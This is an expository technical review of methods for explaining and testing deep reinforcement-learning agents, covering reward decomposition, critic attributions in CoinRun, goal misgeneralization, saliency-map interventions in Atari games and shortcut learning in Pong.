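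All these formulas normally use the agent's own estimates, so they may miss the states that a poorly trained agent handles worst. Huang and colleagues treat errors in the estimates as useful information. They compared two driving policies that crashed about equally often, once every 700 steps and once every 640. The critical states of the less trained policy included two harmless situations, which suggested that it had learned something wrong about traffic. A missing critical state is harder to notice than a wrongly included one, because the viewer has to think of it unprompted. Both teams found that their selections helped people judge agents, though not on every measure.

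A small gap between two value estimates is weak evidence that one action is better than the other. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a critic on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The only reward is 1 for finishing the task, so each value is an estimated probability of success. They compared the critic's values for the states that different actions led to, then continued play from those states to see which action did better. The critic ranked 57% of 195 pairs correctly, little better than guessing. Accuracy was 53% for the half of pairs with the smaller gaps and 71% for the quarter with the largest. In 12 pairs, one action had succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none, and the critic ranked 11 of them correctly.

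### Splitting the value by kind of reward

A large gap doesn't reveal what is at stake. An agent in a racing game might swerve to get closer to the goal or to avoid a crash, and a single number per action cannot distinguish the two. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed splitting the reward into named components and learning a separate action value for each. The components add up to the ordinary action value:

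$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q^\pi_c(s,a), \qquad \Delta_c = Q^\pi_c(s,a_1) - Q^\pi_c(s,a_2)$$

The differences $\Delta_c$ explain why the agent prefers $a_1$ to $a_2$. Positive differences favor $a_1$, and negative ones favor $a_2$.

With many components, the full list is hard to read, so the method also picks out a smaller set. Suppose that firing a spacecraft's main engine scores better than doing nothing by 4 on speed, 3 on crashing and 1 on tilt, but worse by 5 on fuel and 0.5 on distance. The disadvantages total 5.5, and the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them is speed and crashing, which total 7. To show why both are necessary, the method drops the smaller of the two, which leaves 4, and finds the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds 4, which is fuel alone. The short explanation is therefore that lower speed and a lower risk of crashing outweigh the extra fuel used.

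These numbers are only meaningful if each component predicts what the agent will really do. After each step, training moves $Q_c(s,a)$ towards

$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a')$$

where $r_c$ is the reward of type $c$ and $s'$ is the next state. The difficulty is the choice of the next action $a'$. An earlier method let each component choose the action that was best for itself, as if the agent would spend the rest of the game pursuing that one reward. Another used the actions taken during training, including random exploratory ones. Juozapaitis and colleagues use the action with the highest total value for every component. They proved that the components then converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table, though the proof does not cover neural networks.

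In their gridworld, an agent trained by the first method stood directly below a treasure that would end the episode, but kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Its component values showed that it did this because it predicted about the same treasure reward for every action, plus some gold for any action that did not end the episode. The gold estimate was based on the agent fetching the gold next, and the treasure estimate on it fetching the treasure, but the agent did neither.

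In Lunar Lander, where an agent lands a spacecraft, the split exposed a problem with a successful agent. Near the ground, its choices depended on speed and distance to the landing pad, for which the designers had added small rewards to help it learn faster, when they should have depended mostly on avoiding a crash. The agent trained by the faulty method had large positive estimates for rewards that can only be negative. The researchers traced this to the optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights, whose early errors fed back into later training targets. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) reports that some non-experts used reward bars to spot that an agent in a strategy game overestimated the penalties for hitting its own side.

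Later work made the method easier to apply. In 2022, *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extended it to a broad class of actor–critic algorithms. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits the value by time, to show when each kind of reward is expected to arrive. The method still requires named components, which a language model supplies in *TalkToAgent* (2025) by rewriting the code of the reward function.

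Reward decomposition explains an agent's preference in terms of consequences but doesn't show which inputs produced it. The braking agent is penalized only for crashing, so any decomposition would attribute the whole advantage of braking to that penalty, whether the estimate depended on the obstacle or the light.

### Tracing a change in value to the screen

Saliency map methods can connect a forecast to the inputs when applied to the critic's output. In 2020, researchers did this for CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the agent dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end. The agent saw one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time, had no memory, and trained for about two billion steps. The coin was the only reward, so the critic's estimate was roughly the probability of finishing the level, with a slight discount for time. The actor and the critic shared all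 layers except the last.

The researchers did not attribute the value to pixels. They used the third of the network's five convolutional layers, the layers that scan the picture for patterns, because its activity corresponded best to recognizable objects. Let $A(x)$ be the activity of this layer for picture $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, from there to the value estimate. The attribution is

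$$A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients scales the layer's activations gradually from zero to their actual values and adds up the gradient along the way. The resulting scores sum to $\hat{V}(x) - F(0)$, the difference between the value estimate and what the network would output if the layer's activations were all zero.

Integrating along the whole path avoids a weakness of the plain gradient. For the more decisive braking policy, with a brake logit of $20L - 10$, the gradient of the braking probability was only 0.0009 with the light on, but integrating it from $L = 0$ to $L = 1$ gives 0.9999, the full change in probability. The method still needs a starting point, and zero activity in a hidden layer may not correspond to any possible picture.

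The layer had 32 channels, too many to display at once, and each produced a grid of numbers. The researchers collected attributions from a few thousand pictures and used non-negative matrix factorization to summarize the channels as a few groups. This technique approximates a table of numbers as a sum of a few simple patterns with no negative entries. Since attributions can be negative, the researchers first separated the positive and negative parts. They labelled each group by looking at the parts of game pictures that activated it most. With four groups, the labels were buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right.

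With these groups displayed over the game in colour, they looked for moments when events and forecasts disagreed. They ranked steps by a quantity that the training algorithm already used:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^k \big[R_{t+k+1} + \gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+k+1}) - \hat{V}(s_{t+k})\big]$$

Each bracket compares the critic's forecast with the reward that followed plus the next forecast, and $\lambda = 0.95$ gives later steps less weight. An extreme value means something unexpected happened or the forecast was wrong.

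Two of the errors came from misidentified objects. At one point, the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin group. At another, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the agent's own figure, grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw group. A real buzzsaw in the picture also contributed to the fall, but less. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

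The agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory, so it kept moving right and hit the buzzsaw when it came back into view.

### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

Plausible labels are weak evidence, so the researchers tested them by editing the network. If $v$ is the direction in the layer's activity that corresponds to buzzsaws, multiplying the activity by

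$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\|v\|^2}$$

removes that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged ($I$ is the identity matrix). They built this multiplication into the weights of the next layer and ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the share of levels failed, by cause:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
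|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits had the effects expected from the labels, with little effect on other causes of failure. Enemies can turn round, which may explain the 0.97%. The researchers had found the buzzsaw direction through the critic, but removing it changed how the agent moved because the actor uses the same layer.

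The last row shows that the edit had only part of the effect of hiding the buzzsaws. Hiding them raised the failure rate by 31.8 percentage points, while the edit raised it by 12.4, or about 39% as much. The network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws that the display missed. Repeated edits could not achieve more than about 50% of the effect of hiding the buzzsaws without damaging the network's other abilities.

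### Varied training and readable features

The researchers suspected that they could interpret this layer because CoinRun varies the positions of objects from one game level to the next. Their diversity hypothesis is that interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is varied enough at that level of abstraction. An agent that sees only a few game levels can memorize them without learning a general buzzsaw detector.

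To test this, they trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers judged separately how many of eight features in each agent made sense, without being told the number of levels. The table averages their four judgements and the two agents' results on new levels:

| Training levels | Features judged readable | New levels completed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 63% |
| 300 | 13% | 67% |
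| 1,000 | 14% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 99% |

The trend is clear, but the judgements were subjective. For agents trained on 100 levels, the share of features that judges could make sense of ranged from 4% to 53%. The judges could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, because the value estimates of agents trained on few levels rose suspiciously smoothly, as if the network had memorized the time left. The researchers called the hypothesis highly unproven. The two columns also don't rise together. Agents trained on 3,000 levels already completed 90% of new levels, although the judges could make sense of only about a third of their features.

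Attribution scores have a further problem when two things always appear together. In CoinRun, a coin and a long wall both mark the end of every level, because the random levels varied almost everything except the coin's position. If seeing the end should raise the estimate by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both would give the same estimates in every normal level, just as the braking policies with weights of 4 and 0 or 2 and 2 act identically in training.

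### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels with a coin at the far right, next to a wall, and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the failure much rarer.

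The number of coins an agent collects can be a misleading measure of whether it has learned to seek them. In a later experiment described in *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates for 950 pictures from different stages of levels, with and without a coin, to find out what it had learned. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Gradient maps of the estimates highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

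The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the end wall. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent reached it. An actor that sought high value would have stopped there or turned back, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going right. The difference isn't visible in normal levels because the episode ends at the coin.

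The 2020 agent also ignored moved coins when the team tested it. The earlier displays had correctly shown that the coin contributed positively to the value estimate in ordinary levels, but the agent was not pursuing it. In levels with moved coins, the same display usually showed no positive attribution for the coin, and no single feature detected it reliably.

One of the researchers behind the 2020 analysis agreed that the agent was heading for the end of the level, but had reservations about the displays. The agent had trained on the original CoinRun, which paints the agent's speed into a corner of the picture. The altered levels came from a later version without these markings, so the test changed more than the coin's position. The team had also used the altered levels both to choose the feature groups and to compute their attributions. A coin feature might still affect the value slightly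 but be too weak to form its own group. Choosing the groups on ordinary levels and then measuring them on altered ones would distinguish a weak effect from no effect.

Lower attribution can also have two causes. The early layers may fail to detect a coin in an unusual place, or the later layers may give it less weight even when it is detected. The researcher thought both were probably involved. The example pictures used for labelling can mislead because they show only the strongest responses. One feature's examples all contained buzzsaws, but the feature often responded to platforms without buzzsaws.

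### Rules of the game in a critic's estimates

The CoinRun experiments examined what a critic responds to. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) examines whether a critic's estimates also reflect the rules of the environment. The agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. The achievements depend on one another. For example, collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe.

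The method starts from a recorded state and changes one or two things in the agent's input, such as replacing the diamond with stone. Someone who knows the rules predicts how the values of the altered states should rank, and the score is the share of cases in which the critic's values match that prediction. The diamond test uses four versions of each state, with or without the diamond and with or without the pickaxe. The version with both should have the highest value.

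| Expected ranking | States tested | Critic agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe above the other three versions | 3,483 | 95.61% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe above the other three versions | 6,567 | 87.67% |
| Ripe plant above unripe plant | 1,883 | 99.31% |
| Visible water adds most value when health and water are low | 9,473 | 82.25% |
| Visible cow adds most value when health and food are low | 9,692 | 83.24% |

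These results are far above chance (about 25% for the first two rows and 50% for the third). But the diamond test doesn't show that the critic has learned that a diamond requires a pickaxe, because a critic that added a fixed bonus for each would also rank the version with both highest. The water and cow tests are stricter because they compare differences in value. A critic with fixed bonuses would fail them, since it would give water the same extra value however thirsty the agent was.

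The diamond, iron and plant states also came from the moment just before the agent first collected each item. The critic only had to recognize a reward one step away, so the term "world model" overstates what these values show. For common resources, the expected pattern can reverse. A state with stone and a wood pickaxe usually has a lower value than one with stone and no pickaxe, although the agent needs the pickaxe to collect the stone.

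The reason is a shortcut that Naderi and colleagues found in the same critic. The critic's estimates start high and fall towards zero as the agent uses up the available achievements. Because the agent has no memory, the critic uses the inventory to judge progress. The researchers took a state from 20% and one from 80% of the way through each of 10,000 episodes and swapped their inventories. In 89.1% of the pairs, both states had a lower estimate with the later inventory than with the earlier one.

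The estimates also suggested why the agent walked into lava, which it did in 69.0% of episodes. Lava ends the game without a penalty. Just before the agent entered it, the estimate was negative in 71.84% of cases, and food, water or energy was nearly always low. With few achievements left, continuing mostly meant losing health. Losing health gives a reward of −0.1 and regaining it later gives +0.1, but discounting makes the later reward worth less than the loss. A new agent trained with a penalty of 2 for dying did not walk into lava, and it collected diamonds more often.

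The actor doesn't use the critic's estimates during play, so the negative estimate did not directly cause the agent to enter the lava, but it may have contributed during training. If the critic predicts −0.1 and stepping into the lava ends the episode with a return of 0, the return is higher than predicted, so the update makes that step more likely. All the ranking results come from a single trained agent, and another critic might use different shortcuts.

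### When a value estimate explains the action

In a Deep Q-Network, the differences between the value estimates determine the action, apart from any random exploration. An actor–critic agent can act without using what its critic has learned. Gao and colleagues let a fixed policy propose four actions at each step, tried each one in a copy of the game, and took the one that led to the highest value estimate from the critic. This raised success to 70.4%, from 56.9% when the action was chosen by majority vote among the proposals. The policy had not been using some of the critic's information about the consequences of actions. Once the critic's estimates were used to select among the proposals, they did explain the action.

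Actors and critics also need different information. An assembly-line inspector can decide whether to reject a part by looking at it, but needs to know how many parts remain in order to predict the total reward. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) compares agents whose actor and critic share a network with agents that have separate ones. In a set of video games that includes CoinRun, the separate critic held 35% more information than the shared network about which training level the agent was in, while the separate actor held 20% less. A map of a separate critic may therefore highlight scenery that identifies the level but has no influence on the action.

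A mistaken critic can still influence the actor through training. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) analyses a critic that receives only one of the variables that determine the return. The critic greatly exaggerates how sharply value changes with that variable, estimating a curvature of 16.7 when the true curvature is 1.11. An actor trained with this critic drifts away from the best available policy even when it starts there. In such a case, the critic's error helps explain how training produced the policy, but not which inputs the finished policy uses.

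For the braking agent, the possible errors are easy to list. One critic might read only the light and another only the obstacle, and both would be exactly right in training:

| Situation | Probability of braking | True expected return | Critic that reads the light | Critic that reads the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, light on | 0.881 | −1.19 | −1.19 | −1.19 |
| Clear road, light off | 0.119 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
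| Obstacle, light off | 0.119 | −8.81 | 0 | −1.19 |
| Clear road, light on | 0.881 | 0 | −1.19 | 0 |

If the light fails in front of an obstacle, the agent goes with probability 0.881 and its expected return is −8.81. The critic that uses the light predicts 0, so an observer would see no warning in its estimate. The critic that uses the obstacle predicts −1.19, because the agent usually braked for obstacles in training. A critic would need both inputs to predict the return correctly, but it would not learn how to combine them properly from training.

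The second critic is more misleading. A map of its estimate would highlight the obstacle, and the estimate would fall whenever an obstacle appeared, as one would expect of a careful driver. Checking whether the map also applies to the action requires changing the input and recording both the critic's estimate and the probability of braking. Removing the obstacle while the light stays on raises the estimate from −1.19 to 0, but the probability of braking stays at 0.881.

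## Testing an explanation by changing the environment

Removing the obstacle while leaving the light on showed what the braking agent reacts to. This kind of test takes more preparation in a video game, because someone has to work out what an explanation predicts and then change the game so that the prediction could fail.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) recommend writing every claim based on a saliency map in the form "concept X is salient, so the agent has learned R, which produces behaviour B". A popular claim about Breakout then becomes "the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which produces paddle movements that send the ball towards it". A tester can check this claim by moving the tunnel. If the claim is right, the tunnel should be just as salient in its new place, and the agent should aim for it there.

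Few researchers had run such tests. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited one of four saliency or attention methods and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour, but they ran a further experiment for only 3. In one of these experiments, Annasamy and Sycara added a pellet next to a Ms. Pac-Man agent's usual route, and the agent left it there and carried on as in training. The count is a little strict, since it leaves out Mott and colleagues' test with the fish. Some claims were also too vague to test. For example, it is hard to think of an observation that would count against the claim that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

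### Changing the picture or changing the game

An Atari game keeps a set of variables, such as the ball's position, and draws a picture from them. A tester can intervene on the variables or on the finished picture. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention:

| Kind | Picture | Game state | Concept in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changes | Same | Same | Adding noise to the pixels |
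| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Changes | Same | Mirroring the Breakout wall |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Changes | Teleporting the player |

Most saliency methods distort the image the network receives. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, leaves the ball's position in the game unchanged and produces a picture the game could never draw, so the network's output may be a poor guide to how it plays. If a tester instead moves the ball by changing the game's variables, the game draws an ordinary frame and the agent can play on from there. The tester can then watch what the agent does over the next hundred steps, which a blurred frame doesn't allow.

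A fat-hand intervention changes more than the tester intended. Suppose that in the braking agent's simulator, a sensor switches the warning light on whenever an obstacle is present. Deleting the obstacle also turns off the light, and the probability of braking falls from 0.881 to 0.119. The tester would wrongly conclude that the agent brakes for the obstacle rather than the light, which is the error the test was meant to detect.

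Whether an intervention preserves the meaning of a scene depends on the claim being tested. Shifting the Breakout wall sideways keeps the tunnel but changes its distance from the paddle, so it is a fair test of whether the agent recognizes tunnels but a poor test of whether it recognizes tunnels above its paddle.

### Tunnels, scores and enemies

Atrey and colleagues applied the procedure to three claims, using ToyBox to edit the games. For each they made gradient, blur and object-removal maps.

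To test the claim that a Breakout agent detects tunnels in the brick wall and aims at them, researchers mirrored the wall and shifted it sideways by various distances. The tunnel became less salient when the wall moved left and more salient when it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the paddle and the ball to the far left, but the saliency still did not follow the tunnel. They concluded that the tunnel's saliency depended heavily on its location. This is good evidence against a general tunnel detector, but the experiment did not test whether the agent aims at tunnels, because it measured only saliency. The agent may aim at tunnels in some places and not in others, and letting it play on from the altered walls would have shown whether it does.

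The second claim concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Perhaps the agent used the score to find its way along a memorized route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways and recorded the reward and the score's saliency over 1,000 steps, averaging 50 samples. The reward changed, usually because the agent died early, while the saliency stayed much as it was. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency, using object-removal maps:

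| Displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls at every step | 0.119 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 |

The paper's main text describes all but one of these four correlations as insignificant, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of them. This discrepancy hardly matters, because the p-values appear to treat 1,000 consecutive steps as independent measurements, which they aren't, and even the largest correlation accounts for only 7.5% of the variation.

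The score mattered to the agent. Changing the number on the screen changed how well the agent played, so the map correctly highlighted it. But the map could not show how the agent used the score, or which changes to it would do harm. Scores that jumped around apparently did more harm than the others. If the agent had memorized a route and used the score to look up its moves, a fixed score should have been just as harmful, so that explanation doesn't fit very well either.

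The third claim was that the Amidar agent recognizes nearby enemies and so avoids them. Atrey and colleagues first compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved salient enemies closer or further away. With object-removal maps, moving an enemy had almost no effect on its saliency. The slopes for the five enemies ranged from −0.033 to 0.013, and none differed significantly from zero.

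The blur maps, covered in an appendix, are more instructive. In ordinary play, all five enemies were more salient when they were near, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one still showed a clear relation, with a weaker correlation of −0.126. Someone watching the blur maps would have seen a real pattern but probably misjudged its cause. Some of these tests had few samples, though, so they could have missed a weak effect. Again, nobody checked the agent's behaviour, for example by placing an enemy beside the player to see whether the agent turned away.

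These results come from two games and one type of agent, an actor–critic network without a memory, trained with default settings. Atrey and colleagues call that choice arbitrary and say their contribution is the method. The case studies show that plausible readings of saliency maps can fail, but not how often. They do not refute Greydanus and colleagues' claims about Breakout, which concerned agents with a memory. Repeated interventions work badly on such agents because they can still remember the situation from before the change.

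### Editing the memory of a real Atari game

The original Atari games are closed programs, so testers can't simply rewrite their rules. But the console has only 128 bytes of working memory, and in *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) worked out what many of these bytes mean. They tracked the objects on the screen by colour while people and programs played, looked for bytes that rose and fell with an object's position, and altered bytes to see how the picture changed. Their tool lists the objects in 44 games and lets a tester overwrite the memory. On seven games, its object lists agreed closely with those read from the screen (an average F1 score of 94%).

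*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) used this knowledge to build altered games. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, setting ten bytes to zero turns every car black. Other edits need more care. Pong stores the opponent's position in two bytes, and overwriting the wrong one has no effect because the game restores it at the next step.

One of the altered games came from a discovery about Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents that extract a readable list of objects and relations, then use a decision tree to choose an action from it. The tree for Pong based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the height of its paddle is almost as informative as the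 ball's. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the two heights was 99.6%.

Delfosse and colleagues tested whether ordinary deep networks had learned the same shortcut by running them in two altered versions of the game. In one, the opponent is invisible but still plays. In the other, called the lazy enemy, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. With the opponent hidden, the deep agents' scores fell to about the level of random play. Saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible.

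Hiding the opponent distorts only the picture, so the agents might have failed just because a paddle was missing. The lazy enemy is a better test because every object is still there and looks the same, but the opponent's height is no longer linked to the ball's. In *HackAtari*, an agent trained on normal Pong scored 16.0 in that game and −12.6 against the lazy enemy, where random play scored −20.1. An agent trained against the lazy enemy scored 18.1, so the altered game is no harder to learn.

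This is close to the experiment missing from Greydanus and colleagues' study, which inferred from saliency maps that a Pong agent was overfitted to its opponent. They were probably right about overfitting in general, but their maps gave no indication that an agent could use the opponent's paddle in place of the ball. The readable agents were also easy to repair. After the researchers removed the opponent from the list of inputs, the readable agent scored 17.5 in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against an invisible opponent.

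### Agents that fail in easier games

A fall in score is ambiguous if the altered game is harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) therefore concentrated on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. They tested six algorithms on 17 games, playing each version 30 times. The table gives the mean of the middle half of scores for three of the algorithms, before and after the change. DQN is the Deep Q-Network, PPO is a widely used actor–critic algorithm, and IMPALA is another, with a more complex network.

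| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 144 after 123 | 413 after 391 | 247 after 303 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
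| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

To compare games with different scoring, they computed the performance change

$$PC = \frac{(M_{\text{mod}} - R_{\text{mod}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}|}$$

where $M$ is the agent's score and $R$ the score of random play, each in the modified and the original game. If random play scores about −20 in both versions of Pong, the DQN agent's fall from 19 to −15 gives $(5 - 39)/39 = -0.87$. It lost 87% of its advantage over random play.

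About 130 people also played 15 of the games, each learning one game and then trying its altered version. Their scores rose in 13 games, while even IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10. Practice on the original game may account for part of the rise, but it can't explain why the agents got worse.

The paper concludes that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts. That is hard to dispute for Freeway, since an agent that can cross a road full of moving cars ought to manage when they are parked. The evidence from Kangaroo is less clear. The player is supposed to climb to its captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents learn to stay at the bottom and punch. Removing the monkeys removes that source of points. In *HackAtari*, even an agent trained from the start in Kangaroo without enemies scored 0, presumably because it never reached anything that earned reward.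 The fall to 0 therefore shows that the agents had not learned to climb, but not that they relied on a misleading visual cue. Seaquest without enemies has the same problem, because its points come from shooting them.

Some changes did little or no harm. IMPALA hardly suffered from the lazy enemy, so following the opponent's paddle is common among Pong agents but not universal. In Star Gunner, the DQN agent's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 when the flying enemies stood still. Turning all the Breakout bricks red did not hurt the DQN agent, although Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks and saw DQN agents' scores collapse. Atari agents usually receive greyscale pictures, so the effect of a new colour may depend on how much it changes the brightness.

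Agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels handled new colours well, as one would expect, but most changes to the gameplay still made them perform worse.

The newest tool, described in *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), does not depend on the console's memory. It contains more than 45 Atari games rewritten from scratch, so a tester can edit the rules directly. In Kangaroo, for instance, a tester can move the ladders, whose positions the original game does not keep in memory. Training an agent for 100 million steps takes less than an hour on one graphics processor, which makes it practical to train the comparison agents that earlier studies often lacked. PPO agents trained on 15 of these games did worse in most of the altered versions, including simplified ones. The researchers warn that some modifications are not meaningful tests because they change the goal or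 the best strategy, and they recommend reporting changes to appearance, dynamics and reward separately.

### Directions in which a policy is unstable

A tester who edits objects has to guess which ones matter. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looks for the changes to which a policy is most sensitive without assuming that they correspond to objects. For a picture $s$, let $a^*$ be the action with the highest estimated value. The unstable direction is the change of a fixed small size $\epsilon$ that makes some other action look better than $a^*$ by the widest margin:

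$$v = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \Big[\max_a Q(s + \epsilon w, a) - Q(s + \epsilon w, a^*)\Big]$$

If no change of this size alters the preferred action, the expression is zero in every direction. Korkmaz therefore turns the action values into probabilities with a softmax and uses the gradient $g(s)$ of $-\log \pi(a^* \mid s)$. This gradient points in the direction that lowers the probability of $a^*$ fastest.

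One picture's gradient could be a fluke. To find a direction shared by many states, Korkmaz collects $n$ states from ten episodes and computes

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(s_i)\,g(s_i)^{\top}$$

The principal direction $G$ is the unit vector for which $G^\top L\, G$ is largest. It has one number per pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture. Its sign is arbitrary because $-G$ gives the same value. In Pong, $G$ was concentrated where the agent's own paddle moves up and down.

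For a second set of states $S'$, a score between 0 and 1 measures how much of the original sensitivity the new direction captures:

$$\Lambda(S', S) = \frac{G_{S'}^\top L(S)\, G_{S'}}{G_S^\top L(S)\, G_S}$$

The table shows this score for agents of the Deep Q-Network family. The first row compares two runs of the unmodified game.

| Change to the picture | Freeway | Bank Heist | Road Runner | Pong |
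|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Slight rotation | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Blur | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The first row compares two unmodified runs and is needed to interpret the other rows. Pong with compression artefacts scores 0.49, but two unmodified runs of Pong agree no better, so this score is not evidence that the artefacts moved the sensitive direction. Blurring the picture moved it a long way in all four games, so a policy's weak points on a blurred screen can be quite different from those on a sharp one.

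Korkmaz also examined policies trained to resist small changes to the picture. These policies still had shared unstable directions, but the directions were concentrated on fewer pixels and in different parts of the picture. In Road Runner and Freeway, their sensitivity varied much more from one state to the next than that of ordinary policies.

For the braking policy with logit $4L - 2$, the gradient in both training situations is 0 for the obstacle and has a magnitude of about 0.48 for the light, so $G$ points entirely along the light. For $2O + 2L - 2$, $G$ points equally along both inputs. The method therefore distinguishes two policies that behave identically in training, using only the training states. With real images, though, all these changes are distortions. They show which pixels could change a decision, but a tester would still have to edit the game to find out whether those pixels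 matter because of the object drawn there.

### A protocol for testing a claim

These studies suggest that a tester should start with at least two explanations that fit the agent's ordinary play and look for a situation in which they predict different actions. In Pong, "it follows the ball" and "it follows the opponent" predict different actions when the opponent stands still, just as moving the coin in CoinRun separated the coin from the end of the level. The tester should change the game's variables instead of its pixels where possible, try several positions or sizes, and check that the change reaches the network's input and leaves the task solvable. If two cues always appear together, the tester should try all four combinations of present and absent.

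The number of states needed depends on what the tester measures. For single decisions, a reasonable minimum is a few hundred states, taken from separate episodes because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. With 400 yes-or-no results, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points. Scores for whole games vary more. Delfosse and colleagues used 30 games per version in their tests of easier games, which is enough to detect a collapse, but IMPALA's score of 6 against the lazy enemy still had a wide 95% interval, from 1 to 10.

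Researchers can support a claim about one network by testing that network many times, but to support a claim about an algorithm, they need to test several networks trained from different random starting points. Studies commonly use three networks. Beylier and colleagues used ten, which is better.

The main measurement should be the behaviour named in the claim, such as whether the paddle reaches the ball. The action probabilities just after the change show whether the agent reacted, and the return shows whether the change affected performance. Saliency can be recorded too, but it may stay the same while the behaviour changes, as happened with the Amidar score.

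Even a large effect is hard to interpret without controls:

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The unmodified game, run again | Ordinary variation between runs |
| A change of similar size to something irrelevant | A reaction to any unfamiliar picture |
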